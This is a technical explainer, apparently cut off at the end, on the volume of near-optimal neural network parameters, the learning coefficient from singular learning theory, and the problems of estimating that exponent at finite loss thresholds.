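# Estimating the volume of near-optimal neural network parameters and its scaling exponent

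## Near-optimal volume and its exponent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is a search for parameter values that make the network's outputs fit some data. The loss measures how poorly they fit, for example as the average squared error or the average negative log-probability that the network gives to the right answers. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, until it settles near a minimum, a point w\* with no lower-loss point close by. Below, d is the number of parameters, which ranges from a few thousand in a toy network to many billions in a large language model, and n is the number of data points.

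Points right next to a minimum have nearly the same loss as the minimum itself, and the near-optimal volume measures how much room they take up. Pick a threshold ε and collect every parameter setting near w\* whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε:

V(ε) = volume of { w near w\* : L(w) − L(w\*) < ε }

V(ε) shrinks as the threshold tightens, roughly as a power of ε, and the exponent is called the learning coefficient, λ. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed from 2001 on, and researchers now use it to measure how complex a trained network is. They nearly always estimate it indirectly, from the behaviour of a noisy version of gradient descent. They could also follow the definition more directly, by measuring the volume at several thresholds and calculating the exponent from those measurements.

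"Near w\*" means inside a small ball in which no point has lower loss than w\*. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls the exponent for that ball the local learning coefficient. The exponent for the whole parameter space is the global learning coefficient, which is the smallest of the local values at the global minima. Strictly, L is the population loss, an average over the entire distribution that the data come from. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) stresses the distinction between this and the loss on n particular examples, which varies with the examples drawn. Experimenters have only the n examples, so they use the loss on those and hope the difference is small.

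Curvature mostly determines the local shape of the loss. The Hessian is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w\*, and its eigenvalues h are the curvatures along d perpendicular axes. At a minimum of the loss, no eigenvalue is negative. The loss climbs steeply along an axis with a large eigenvalue. Along an axis with a zero eigenvalue, it is flat to second order but may still rise more slowly, for instance as a fourth power. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the rank of the Hessian. In neural networks the rank is typically well below d, which is the main reason λ is interesting.

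### Which volume?

The ordinary d-dimensional volume (the uniform measure) of the low-loss region is infinite if some direction in parameter space has no effect on the loss. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) give an example in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Several pixels in their set of small handwritten-digit images are never used, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the loss. One solution is to measure only the part of the region inside a bounded ball or box, as Lau and colleagues do. Another is to replace the uniform measure with a Gaussian one, usually the distribution from which the network's initial weights are drawn. The total Gaussian measure is one, so V(ε) is then the probability that a randomly initialized network already lies in the region.

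The choice of density changes V(ε) but not λ, provided that the density is smooth and positive at the minimum. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, note that under those conditions, and on a bounded parameter space, λ is a rational number no larger than d/2. A density that vanishes where the model is degenerate can make λ larger than d/2. Nobody initialises networks with such a density, so this exception matters mostly for unusual priors.

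### Logarithms, and why guessing fails

If one basin is twice as wide as another along every axis in d dimensions, its volume is 2^d times as large. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) bases its explanation of why training finds flat minima on this observation. With a million parameters, the volume ratio is about 10^301,030, far above the double-precision limit of about 10^308. Researchers therefore work with log V, because the logarithm turns a product over axes into a sum and grows only in proportion to d.

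The same arithmetic makes the most obvious way of measuring V(ε) impractical in high dimensions. This method draws parameters at random from the chosen measure and counts the fraction whose loss is below the threshold. The estimate is unbiased and easy to program, and it works well in two or three dimensions. Suppose the loss is w₁² + … + w_d², the draws are uniform over the cube [−1, 1]^d, and the threshold is a generous ε = 1. About 79% of draws succeed for d = 2, about one in 400 for d = 10, and about two in 10^70 for d = 100, which is too rare for any computer to find one.

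Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that if a single guess succeeds with probability p, the average number of guesses needed is 1/p. For a real network, p is far smaller than in the toy cube. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability that random initial weights would match the trained language model Pythia 31M closely enough for the two models' predictions to diverge by no more than 0.01 nats on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They got about one in 10^360,000,000, or between eleven and twelve factors of ten for each of the model's 31 million parameters. Their estimator tends to come out low, so the true probability may be many orders of magnitude larger, but it would still be too small for guessing to be practical.

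Guessing weights at random has worked on very small problems. In 2024 experiments that Pakman and colleagues review, Peleg and Hein sampled random weights until the network classified every training example correctly. They used two classes and at most 32 examples, and the computation required grows quickly with more of either. Fitting 32 labels is also easier than reaching a loss within some tiny ε of the minimum.

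### The power law

For small thresholds the volume obeys

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant and m is a whole number between 1 and d, the multiplicity. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out and the law is a plain power. On a plot of log V against log ε that is a straight line with slope λ. When m is larger the line bends slightly, and goes on bending less and less as ε falls.

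An equivalent definition needs no constant. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, write it as

λ = − lim log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ] as ε → 0

so λ is the number of times the volume halves when the threshold halves. If λ = 3, cutting ε in half leaves an eighth of the volume. Factors other than two work equally well with the matching logarithm. For anyone who hopes to measure λ from volumes this form is the encouraging one, since it calls for the ratio of two volumes and neither volume on its own. The discouraging part is the limit: at any threshold an experimenter can reach, the ratio gives a local slope, which may sit some way from λ.

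### Four cases by hand

**A bowl.** Let the loss be ½(h₁w₁² + … + h_d w_d²) with every h positive. The region below ε is an ellipsoid whose half-width along axis i is √(2ε/hᵢ). Its volume is the volume of the unit ball times the product of those half-widths:

V(ε) = [π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · (2ε)^(d/2) / √(h₁h₂…h_d)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Each of the d half-widths contributes a factor √ε, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. The curvatures affect only the constant, so a bowl a thousand times steeper than another has much less volume at every threshold but the same exponent. Statisticians call models with this shape regular, and for them λ is always half the parameter count. The classical treatment fails if any of the h's is zero, because the right-hand side of the formula is then infinite.

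With one parameter w and loss w⁴, the loss is below ε when w is between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). The volume is therefore V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. This is half the λ of 1/2 for the loss w², so, loosely speaking, a direction in which the loss grows as w⁴ counts as half a parameter. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the half-width of the interval is 0.01 for w⁴, a hundred times the 0.0001 for w².

Suppose the loss forms a valley, with positive curvature along only d₁ of the d axes and constant loss along the rest. Inside a box, the low-loss region is a d₁-dimensional ellipsoid extended along the flat axes. The flat axes contribute a factor to the volume that doesn't depend on ε, and the ellipsoid contributes a factor proportional to ε^(d₁/2). So λ = d₁/2, which is half the Hessian rank, and m = 1.

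Valleys are common in neural networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the network's output. Each such unit therefore gives a direction along which the loss is constant. The valley floor is curved, because the settings with equal output lie along hyperbolas, but this curvature does not affect the exponent. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves the general result for networks with polynomial activations and squared error. If the derivative of the map from parameters to functions has constant rank near every best-fitting parameter, then λ is half that rank and the multiplicity is one.

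**A crossing.** The last case is the smallest network with a genuinely awkward minimum: two weights in series, output a·b·x, with zero as the correct output. Up to a constant the squared error is (ab)². Its minima form a cross, the line a = 0 together with the line b = 0. Away from the centre each arm is an ordinary valley with λ = 1/2. At the centre the Hessian is entirely zero and the volume takes a little integration. Confine both weights to the range −1 to 1. The region below ε is where |ab| < √ε, and its area is

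V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

The crossing adds the logarithm, which makes m = 2, but it does not lower λ, because the power is still 1/2. The extra area lies in the thin tails along the arms of the cross. The ratio of V(ε) to √ε grows without limit as ε falls, but very slowly, and a slope fitted over a few decades of ε will include part of the logarithm's effect and come out below 1/2.

### Why there is a law at all

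Suppose that near the minimum the loss were a monomial, u₁^κ₁ · u₂^κ₂ · … , and that a small box around the point u had volume proportional to another monomial, u₁^τ₁ · u₂^τ₂ · … . With a single coordinate, u^κ < ε means u < ε^(1/κ), and integrating u^τ up to that limit gives a multiple of ε^((τ+1)/κ). With several coordinates, there is an exponent (τ+1)/κ for each. The smallest exponent gives the largest contribution when ε is tiny, so it is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that have it. If two or more coordinates tie for the smallest exponent, the volume gains a logarithmic factor for each one beyond the first. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) states this rule precisely. For (ab)², both exponents are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, which agrees with the area above. Lau and colleagues give the example w₁²w₂⁴, whose exponents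 are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

Real losses are not monomials, but Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that a change of coordinates, made patch by patch, can turn the loss into a monomial times a nonzero factor that does not affect the exponent. The factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume takes the same form. For example, substituting w₁ = u and wᵢ = u·vᵢ for the other coordinates turns the bowl w₁² + … + w_d² into u²(1 + v₂² + … + v_d²) and the volume element into u^(d−1), so the rule gives (d−1+1)/2 = d/2. A finite number of patches covers the neighbourhood, and the patch with the smallest exponent dominates the sum. Each patch's exponent is a ratio of whole numbers, so λ is rational. The theorem applies to analytic losses, meaning losses that equal their own power series near each point. Networks with kinks in their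 activations, such as ReLU networks, can fall outside it, although the theory's conditions are sufficient and not always necessary.

### What a change of coordinates preserves

V(ε) depends on how a network is parameterized, and the same network can be parameterized in different ways. For example, someone could store a weight in different units, or store the sum and difference of two weights instead of the weights themselves. Measuring every weight in units a tenth the size multiplies V(ε) by 10^d.

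λ and m do not move. The proof that Lau and colleagues give takes three lines. Let a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse carry one parametrisation into another, so that corresponding points have equal loss. Close to the minimum such a map stretches volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The new volume therefore lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε) at every threshold. On a log-log plot the curve can shift up or down and wobble within a fixed band, and its slope over a long enough run stays put. The constant c in the power law has no such protection. Nor do measures of flatness that rely on the Hessian's eigenvalues, which the ReLU rescaling above can change at will.

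A smooth change of variables can change the exponent λ if its inverse is not smooth. For example, the map w = u³ is smooth, but its inverse has infinite slope at zero. Substituting it turns the loss w² into u⁶, and under a uniform measure in u the exponent falls from 1/2 to 1/6. So λ depends on both the loss and the parametrisation, though smooth changes of variables with smooth inverses leave it unchanged.

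Because of this invariance, an estimator that gets log V wrong by the same amount at every threshold still gives the right λ, but an error that varies with the threshold distorts the estimated exponent.

### Bounds from the Hessian rank

Finding monomial coordinates for a real network is not feasible, but the Hessian rank d₁ pins λ down to a range:

d₁/2 ≤ λ ≤ d₁/2 + (d − d₁)/4

Both bounds follow from choosing coordinates near the minimum in which the loss is a quadratic in d₁ variables plus a remainder that depends only on the other d − d₁. The exponents of the two parts add because they share no variables. The quadratic contributes d₁/2 and the remainder contributes at least zero, which gives the lower bound. The remainder has no quadratic terms, and it has no cubic terms because a leading cubic term would be negative on one side of the minimum. It therefore rises no faster than a fourth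 power, so each of its variables adds at most 1/4, which gives the upper bound.

The lower bound is a known result. The upper bound was proved in the online forum post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (2024), using the Bayesian integral described below rather than the splitting. The first version of the post had (d − d₁)/3 in the last term, until Dmitry Vaintrob spotted the sharper constant. The author did not find the bound in a literature search, but it was already in the literature for losses that are sums of squares. Graziani quotes a corollary of Lin's that implies λ ≤ (d + r)/4, where r is the rank of the matrix of first derivatives of the terms being squared. At an exact fit, r equals the Hessian rank, so the two formulas are the same.

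Here are the worked cases against the bounds, with w₁²w₂⁴ added:

| Loss near the minimum | d | d₁ | Lower bound | λ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | d | d | d/2 | d/2 | d/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Valley | d | d₁ | d₁/2 | d₁/2 | d₁/2 + (d − d₁)/4 |
| (ab)² at the crossing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

These bounds are tighter when fewer eigenvalues are zero. With a million parameters and half of the eigenvalues zero, λ lies between 250,000 and 375,000, which is decent for a quantity so hard to compute. With 99% of them zero, the range is 5,000 to 252,500, which is too wide to be of much use. Computed eigenvalues are never exactly zero, so the rank depends on the cut-off chosen for treating them as zero.

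### What the exponent says about a network

Specifying which part of a ball B contains the good parameters takes −log₂[V(ε)/Vol(B)] bits, since each bit can cut the candidate volume in half. By the halving formula, λ can therefore be read as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. In a regular model with a million parameters, that is 500,000 bits, or half a bit per parameter. In a degenerate network it is fewer, because many of the parameters need little or no extra precision.

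A network with low λ has not necessarily found a simple solution. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived model that has a single parameter w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x). Let f₁ be the identity function and f₂ a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁ and the squared error is quadratic in the distance from 1, so λ = 1/2. At w = 0 it computes f₂ and the error grows as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. If lower λ meant greater simplicity, the random table would be simpler than the identity function. λ measures how much precision this particular model needs to express a function, and it is an open question whether that tracks simplicity in any broader sense for realistic networks.

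The other use of λ is in Bayesian statistics, where it began. A Bayesian learner does not choose one parameter setting. It averages over all of them, with weights proportional to the prior density times e^(−nL), and the total weight, the marginal likelihood, scores the model as a whole. Settings whose excess loss is much above 1/n get almost no weight. The total is therefore roughly e^(−nL(w\*)) times V(1/n), and its negative logarithm is

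n·L(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder

up to the random fluctuation of the loss on n examples. In a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the well-known Bayesian information criterion. In a singular model λ replaces d/2.

Drton and Plummer show how far λ can be from half the parameter count. Their model is a mixture of two bell curves of known width, with three parameters: the two centres and the share of the data that each curve accounts for. They drew 200 datasets at each of several sizes n between 50 and 100 points, computed the marginal likelihood of each dataset relative to its likelihood under the true distribution, and measured how twice the logarithm of this ratio changes with log n. The theoretical slope is −2λ. When the data came from two separated bell curves, the measured slope was −2.98, close to the −3 that the parameter count predicts.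 When the data came from a single bell curve, the slope was −1.62, much closer to the −1.5 that singular learning theory predicts (λ = 3/4) than to −3. The model was the same in both cases, so λ depends on the data distribution as well as on the architecture. They computed each marginal likelihood using ten million random draws from the prior, which is practical in three dimensions.

Prediction error also depends on the exponent λ. According to Furman and Lau, a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds the best achievable by about λ/n, where n is the number of data points. With n = 10,000, the excess is about 0.05 nats per prediction for λ = 500 and 0.005 for λ = 50, whatever d is. This theorem is about averaging over the posterior, whereas gradient descent produces a single set of parameters. Furman and Lau say nobody knows whether the link to generalisation carries over to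 networks trained this way.

### Two neighbouring ideas

The volume hypothesis is more about V than about its exponent. As Pakman and colleagues state it, among all the weights that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up far more volume than those that don't, so nearly any method of finding a fit will tend to find a good one. If so, generalisation comes mostly from the architecture and less from gradient descent. The evidence is mixed. Random guessing on tiny datasets gave worse networks than gradient descent, while density estimates on larger datasets mostly favoured the hypothesis. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, the hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width.

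The Langevin estimate is the usual way to get λ without measuring volume. It runs gradient descent from the trained network, with random noise in every step and a weak pull back towards the starting point, and averages the loss along the way. Lau and colleagues estimate λ as n/log n times the amount by which that average exceeds the starting loss. If the loss barely rises as the parameters move, many nearby parameters also have low loss, and λ is small. The method scales to large networks because it needs only ordinary training steps on small batches of data, and Lau and colleagues ran it on networks with 100 million parameters. However, the average is wrong if the chain has not explored the region around its starting point, and for most networks there is no known λ to check the estimate against.

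Its popularity comes partly from a belief that the volume can't be measured directly. One guide for people who want to improve these estimates says that measuring high-dimensional volume directly is hard, and that "We don't do this." Measuring it by sampling at random from the prior is certainly hard, but this is less clearly true of methods that don't rely on random samples landing in the region. One such method starts at the minimum, where the loss is already low, and moves outwards until the loss crosses the threshold. Another starts with the whole prior and shrinks it in stages, each keeping a sizeable fraction of the last, so that a probability like one in 10^70 becomes a product of a few hundred moderate probabilities.

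## Reading the exponent at finite loss thresholds

The learning coefficient is a limit, and nobody can measure a volume at ε = 0. An experimenter can only measure how steeply log V falls at the thresholds within reach. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define this local slope as

λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε

It tends to λ as ε goes to zero. In practice the derivative becomes a difference between two thresholds:

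λ̂ = log(V₁/V₂) / log(ε₁/ε₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the volumes at ε₁ and ε₂. This is the halving formula for λ with any factor in place of two, and without the limit. At finite thresholds, λ̂ is exactly the average of the local slope between log ε₂ and log ε₁, so it hides any change of slope in between.

One threshold is not enough to read λ accurately, because although log V / log ε also tends to λ, the constant c in the power law biases it at any finite ε. For example, the bowl w₁² + … + w_d² with a million parameters has λ = 500,000, but log c is about −5.5 million, so the single-threshold reading at ε = 10⁻⁸ is about 798,000. The slope of log V against log ε between any two thresholds cancels the constant and gives exactly 500,000.

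### The logarithm bends the line

For most losses the two-threshold estimate is not exact. At the crossing (ab)², V(ε) is proportional to √ε · (1 + ½ ln 1/ε), so the local slope is

λ(ε) = 1/2 − 1/(2 + ln 1/ε)

The slope is 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.45 at ε = 10⁻⁸, and it tends to 0.5 as ε approaches 0. It comes within 1% of that limit only when ε is about 10⁻⁸⁶ or smaller.

A multiplicity of m lowers the slope by roughly (m − 1)/ln(1/ε). This is negligible for a network with λ in the hundreds of thousands if m is small, but m may also be large. When losses that share no variables are summed, their exponents add, and so do their values of m − 1. A thousand separate crossings together therefore have λ = 500 and m = 1,001. At ε = 10⁻⁴, their combined slope is about 12% below λ, compared with 18% for a single crossing.

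Someone who knew m could correct for it. Between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸, the two-threshold estimate for a single crossing is 0.435, and adding back the expected effect of m = 2 gives 0.510. But nobody knows m for a real network, and it is hard to infer from the volumes. Over this range, a pure power law with exponent 0.435 stays within 5% of the true area, so distinguishing it from the true scaling requires knowing log V to within a few hundredths of a nat.

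### Crossovers give no warning

The slope can also change because the loss has a different shape at different scales. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with one parameter and the loss δw² + w⁴, where δ is small. The two terms are equal at w = √δ, where each is δ². Well above ε = δ² the quartic term dominates and the slope is close to 1/4. Well below it the quadratic term dominates and the slope is close to 1/2. (The paper writes δ as c² and prints the crossover as c^(1/4), which should be c⁴.)

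| ε | Local slope for (ab)² | Local slope for δw² + w⁴, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.349 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.411 | 0.262 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.437 | 0.362 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.451 | 0.495 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who measured the second loss only between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ would see an almost perfectly straight line on the log-log plot and estimate λ at about 0.25, half its true value. A straight line is therefore no evidence that the slope has reached its limit.

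The exponent λ is defined in the limit of zero threshold, and an arbitrarily small change in the loss can make it jump. Jaudon (2026), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds and Real Log Canonical Thresholds with Signs*, considers the function x² + y² + tz², whose exponent is 1 at t = 0 and 3/2 for every positive t. A measurement of finite precision cannot distinguish t = 0 from t = 10⁻³⁰, so it cannot determine λ for such a loss. The slope at a fixed threshold changes continuously with t.

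A network has a great many curvatures, spread over many orders of magnitude, so it may be in the middle of a crossover at every threshold. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found this in the language model Pythia-1B. They estimated the curvature spectrum of each of its 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) at 154 points in training, and put the curvatures h into the formula

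q(τ, r) = ½ Σ τr²hᵢ / (1 + τr²hᵢ)

For a quadratic loss, a perfect Langevin estimate would return q. The inverse temperature τ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss, and r is the width of a Gaussian prior around the trained weights. A direction adds one half to q if its curvature is far above 1/(τr²) and almost nothing if it is far below.

Ji and colleagues found no gap in the spectrum. A gap would have made q level off over some range of τ, and that plateau would have been a natural value to report. Instead, between τr² = 10⁴ and 10⁶, q grew roughly as (τr²)^0.6, so a tenfold increase in τ multiplied it by about four. q depends even more steeply on the loss. The average excess loss at a given τ is q/τ, which falls as τ^−0.4, so q scales roughly as the −1.5 power of that loss, and halving the loss nearly triples q. A slope measured on a Pythia model therefore means little without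 the loss threshold at which it was measured.

### Which slope does a user want?

Someone checking an estimator against a theorem needs the limiting exponent. So does anyone who needs a number that stays the same under every smooth change of coordinates, because the slope at a finite loss threshold can change with the coordinates.

The slope near ε = 1/n is more useful to a statistician with n data points. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) motivates this scale with a code for regular models that rounds the parameters to a grid with spacing of about 1/√n. The rounding changes the model's predicted distribution by about 1/n nats of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. In the crossover example with δ = 0.001, the quadratic term becomes visible at around a million data points. With 10,000 points, 1/4 describes the model better than its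 true learning coefficient of 1/2. In a model with a large λ, the relevant threshold is closer to λ/n, the typical excess loss under the posterior.

Bushnaq and colleagues want to know how many parameters a network's computation uses. They expect training to leave some noise in the weights, and two networks that differ only by that noise should count as the same. They therefore keep ε finite and call 2λ(ε) the effective parameter count at that noise scale. They suggest that ε could be set by the variance between networks trained on the same task from different random seeds, but they leave the general choice open.

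Langevin estimates also have a finite resolution, though people usually don't report it. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, break the statistics of text into patterns of decreasing strength. They prove, under some assumptions, that removing the weak patterns from the data hardly changes the estimate. Raising the inverse temperature makes the estimate sensitive to rarer patterns, such as uncommon pairs of neighbouring tokens. For experiments on Pythia-6.9B they give nβ = 10, where nβ plays the role of τ above. At that setting, an estimate of 10 corresponds to an average excess loss of one nat, which is far from the limit ε → 0.

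Their theorem may not cover those settings. It requires a bound on the loss's curvature, which is 30 for these experiments. Chen and Murfet found no measured value for a large language model, and they cite a value of 150 for a small image network.

### What the volume alone can reveal

Suppose someone knew V(ε) exactly at every threshold. Grulha (2026), in *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets*, works out how much that would tell them, for functions of complex variables. The power law is only the first term of a series, whose later terms have larger exponents and their own powers of log(1/ε). Grulha recovers the series one term at a time:

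1. The limit of log V / log ε gives the leading exponent.
2. Dividing V by ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(p−1) for p = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a finite, nonzero limit for exactly one p, which is the multiplicity m.
3. That finite limit is the constant c.
4. Subtracting the term leaves a remainder, and the procedure starts again on it.

The series in the theorem has only one power of the logarithm for each exponent, but the area for (ab)² has two terms with the same exponent, √ε · ln(1/ε) and √ε. In such cases, step 4 has to go through the lower powers of the logarithm before it reaches the next exponent.

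Complex and real exponents can differ. For x² + y² + z², Jaudon gives a threshold of 1 over the complex numbers and 3/2 over the reals. Grulha's argument should still apply to real losses, because it relies only on the form of the series, which is the same for real volumes.

Changing to monomial coordinates produces a list of candidate exponents, and unnecessary extra changes of coordinates can add more. The smallest candidate always appears in the volume V, but contributions from the others can cancel, so an experimenter can't reconstruct the whole list even from exact volumes.

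Real measurements are more limited, because each step of the procedure requires ε → 0. For Grulha's function x⁴ + x²y³ + y⁷, the first two exponents of the volume are 5/6 and 6/7. They differ by 1/42, so ε must fall by a factor of 10⁴² for the second term to shrink tenfold relative to the first, and no experiment will separate the two terms. This hardly affects an estimate of λ, because any positively weighted sum of the two terms has a slope between 0.833 and 0.857.

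### Errors that come from the loss

Using too few examples can distort the measured exponent. If the network at w\* matches the data distribution, the measured excess loss of a nearby network with true excess loss ε varies by about √(2ε/n) between samples of n examples. This variation is 14% of ε at ε = 100/n and larger than ε at ε = 1/n. At or below ε = 1/n, the slope mostly depends on the particular sample. A small sample can also hide constraints. With squared error, an exact fit and a single output, each example constrains at most one direction, so the Hessian computed from 1,000 examples has rank at most 1,000, even if the full data distribution constrains far more directions.

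**A point that is not a minimum.** Chen and Murfet think it unlikely that a trained language model sits at a local minimum of the population loss. Suppose the network's loss is Δ above that of a true minimum nearby, and the experimenter measures excess loss from the network. The effective threshold is then ε + Δ, so V is proportional to (ε + Δ)^λ and the local slope is

λ(ε) = λ · ε/(ε + Δ)

At ε = Δ the slope is half of λ, and it is within 10% of λ only when ε is at least 9Δ. Smaller thresholds reduce the logarithmic bias but increase this error.

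One remedy is to replace the loss with one that has its minimum at the trained network by construction. Bushnaq and colleagues use the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's, while Ji and colleagues use the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions. Both are zero at the trained weights and never negative, so Δ = 0. However, this changes what the exponent measures, because a network can have the same average training loss as the original while giving different outputs, and the new loss penalizes that difference. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the new loss's exponent is therefore at least as large as the training loss's.

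Graziani notes that the exponent at a point is the same for every sufficiently small neighbourhood, but how small depends on the loss, and nobody knows it for a real network. At a finite threshold, the neighbourhood's radius r matters directly, because a quadratic direction constrains the region only if the loss along it reaches ε within distance r, which requires h > 2ε/r². In the formula for q, doubling r has the same effect as quadrupling τ.

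Ji and colleagues set an explicit boundary that requires, among other conditions, a sampled network to stay within 0.02 nats of the original's predictions and no weight matrix to move by more than half its typical size. They drew 256 random displacements for each combination of component and checkpoint in a smaller panel. When the displacements were 2.5% of a weight's typical size, all 256 stayed inside the boundary for 99.96% of the combinations, but this fell to 52% when the displacements were 20%. Langevin chains with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, so they averaged over a region much larger than "local" suggests.

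Single-precision numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so an excess smaller than that can't be resolved in a loss stored near 1. Rounding inside the network adds further error. Ji and colleagues computed in double precision, where the spacing is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The weights also lie on a grid. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the neighbours of 1 are 0.9961 and 1.0078. If the loss is (w − 1)² and ε is below 10⁻⁵, the minimum is the only grid point with loss below ε, and the slope drops to zero. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) describes the same effect in statistical models with discrete parameters. Once there is enough data to distinguish neighbouring grid points, the parameter stops contributing to the model's measured complexity, much as some physical systems lose degrees of freedom at low temperature.

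### The error budget

When λ is large, it can be estimated with small relative error even if the estimated volume ratio is far off. The error in λ̂ is the error in log(V₁/V₂) divided by log(ε₁/ε₂). If λ = 10⁶ and the thresholds differ by a factor of 10, the log-volumes differ by 10⁶ × ln 10, or about 2.3 million nats. Estimating λ to within 10% then allows an error of about 230,000 nats, which is a factor of 10^100,000 in the volume ratio. For λ = 5, the same accuracy allows an error of only 1.15 nats, a factor of about three.

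Errors that are equal at both thresholds cancel, which matters because even a small relative error in a log-volume can be large in absolute terms. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a log-probability of about −830 million nats for Pythia 31M. An error of 0.1% in that number is 830,000 nats, which would shift λ̂ by about 360,000 if it occurred at only one of the two thresholds.

Most real errors lie somewhere in between. An error of b(ε) in log V shifts the local slope by the derivative of b with respect to log ε. If an estimator misses a larger fraction of the region at loose thresholds than at tight ones, its estimate of V grows too slowly with ε, and λ̂ is too low. Independent random errors at the two thresholds add in quadrature, so each could have a standard deviation of about 163,000 nats in the example above. Using the same random draws at both thresholds can reduce the error in λ̂, because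 part of the noise is then common to both and cancels in the difference.

Moving the thresholds further apart reduces the effect of fixed-size errors on the estimate. With a factor of 100 between them, the allowance doubles to 460,000 nats. But the estimate then averages over a wider range of slopes, so the wider spacing is not worthwhile if the slope changes as fast as q does in Pythia-1B. One can also estimate the exponent without measuring any volume, by using points spread uniformly below a single threshold, which nested sampling supplies.

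### Ranking by volume and by exponent

Cancelling log c helps in estimating λ but discards information. Lau and colleagues note that some researchers use log c as a complexity measure in its own right. A minimum with the larger λ can even have the larger volume at every threshold used in practice if its c is large enough.

Compare a basin with loss w² to one with loss 10⁸w⁴. Their exponents are 1/2 and 1/4, so the second basin is the more degenerate. But its half-width is 0.01 · ε^(1/4), compared with ε^(1/2) for the first. The two are equal at ε = 10⁻⁸. At every looser threshold the basin with loss w² has more volume, despite its larger exponent. More generally, basins A and B with pure power laws have equal volumes when

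ln(1/ε) = (log c_B − log c_A) / (λ_B − λ_A)

and the basin with the smaller exponent is the larger one only below that threshold.

For a Bayesian learner, the switch happens at a particular amount of data. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, apply this idea to grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later performs well on new data. They compare the basins of memorising and generalising solutions by their learning coefficients. If two basins have similar training loss, the one with the smaller λ eventually gets more posterior weight as n grows, and the preference can switch sharply at a critical sample size. That size depends on the constants as well as λ. Cullen and colleagues also distinguish the Bayesian preference from when training moves between basins. *Math for AI safety*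 (2026) calls it a central open question whether this geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

In high dimensions, the constants can delay the switch until ε is extremely small. Doubling every curvature of a regular network with a million parameters lowers log c by half a million times ln 2, or about 347,000 nats. Suppose two basins differ by that much in log c, and the one with the smaller c has an exponent lower by 10,000. Their volumes are equal at ln(1/ε) = 34.7, or ε ≈ 10⁻¹⁵. A Bayesian learner's typical excess loss is about λ/n, so with exponents of 500,000 and 490,000, reaching that threshold takes more than 5 × 10²⁰ data points. With less data, the learner would put more posterior weight on the basin with the higher exponent.

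## Estimating basin volume along random directions

A trained network lies inside the near-optimal region, so one can start there and move all the weights along a straight line in a random direction until the loss crosses the threshold. The distance covered is the region's radius in that direction, and enough of these radii determine the region's volume.

In two dimensions a thin wedge of radius r has an area proportional to r². In d dimensions a thin cone has a volume proportional to r^d, and adding up the cones gives

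V(ε) = ω · (average of r(u)^d over all directions u), with ω = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1)

where ω is the volume of the unit ball. The radial estimator replaces the average over all directions with an average over N random ones:

V̂ = ω · [ r(u₁)^d + … + r(u_N)^d ] / N

Dividing a vector of d independent normal random numbers by its length gives a random direction. A binary search then finds the radius, which is the distance along that direction where the loss reaches ε. The search starts with one distance where the loss is below ε and one where it is above, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the crossing. Each test takes one evaluation of the loss and no gradients.

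### What a straight line can reach

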